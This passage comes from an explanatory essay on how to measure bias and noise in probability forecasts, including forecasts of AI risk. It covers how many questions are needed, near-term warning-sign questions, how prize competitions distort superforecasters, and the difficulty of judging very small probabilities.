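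The choice of questions can also make justified worry look like bias. On the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A set like this favors people who give low numbers for everything.

Researchers need many questions, because a single outcome can't show whether a forecaster was biased or unlucky. We can't know, for example, whether Nate Silver's estimate that Hillary Clinton had a 70 percent chance of winning in 2016 was a good one. In a simulation by Satopää and colleagues, the estimates of bias and noise became steadily more precise as the number of questions rose from 10 to 200. Their comparisons of real forecasts used between 87 and 191 questions. They estimated bias only for groups, because estimating it for individuals is much harder.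 The method therefore couldn't show whether the woman is too pessimistic, but it could compare the third of respondents who gave the highest control risks with the third who gave the lowest.

Karger and colleagues prefer this method for judging forecasters, and they suggest asking about near-term warning signs that are closely related to a long-run danger but only weakly related to one another. For AI, these might include specific accidents or failures of oversight within the next year. Such questions would test people's pessimism about AI more directly than questions about elections or bond prices. If the warning signs were closely related to one another, one surprise would affect all the answers, and 50 questions could provide little more evidence than one.

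Competition for prizes can also bias forecasts. Satopää and colleagues found that superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams in the last ten days or so before a question closed, because their estimates fell too low. They suspect that some superforecasters wanted to come first and so rounded the probabilities of unlikely events down toward zero. This usually improves the score slightly but worsens it badly in the rare cases when the event happens. A forecaster with that habit would be a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe. Scoring forecasters against a fixed standard instead of ranking them would reduce the temptation.

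Even a well-designed test gives little evidence about whether people judge very small probabilities accurately. Suppose someone gives a 2 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and only one happens. If 2 percent was right every time, there was still a 40 percent chance of seeing one disaster or none, so the result is only weak evidence of pessimism. It is much easier to show that people judge events with a 20 percent chance accurately, but those same people could still be too gloomy about extinction.
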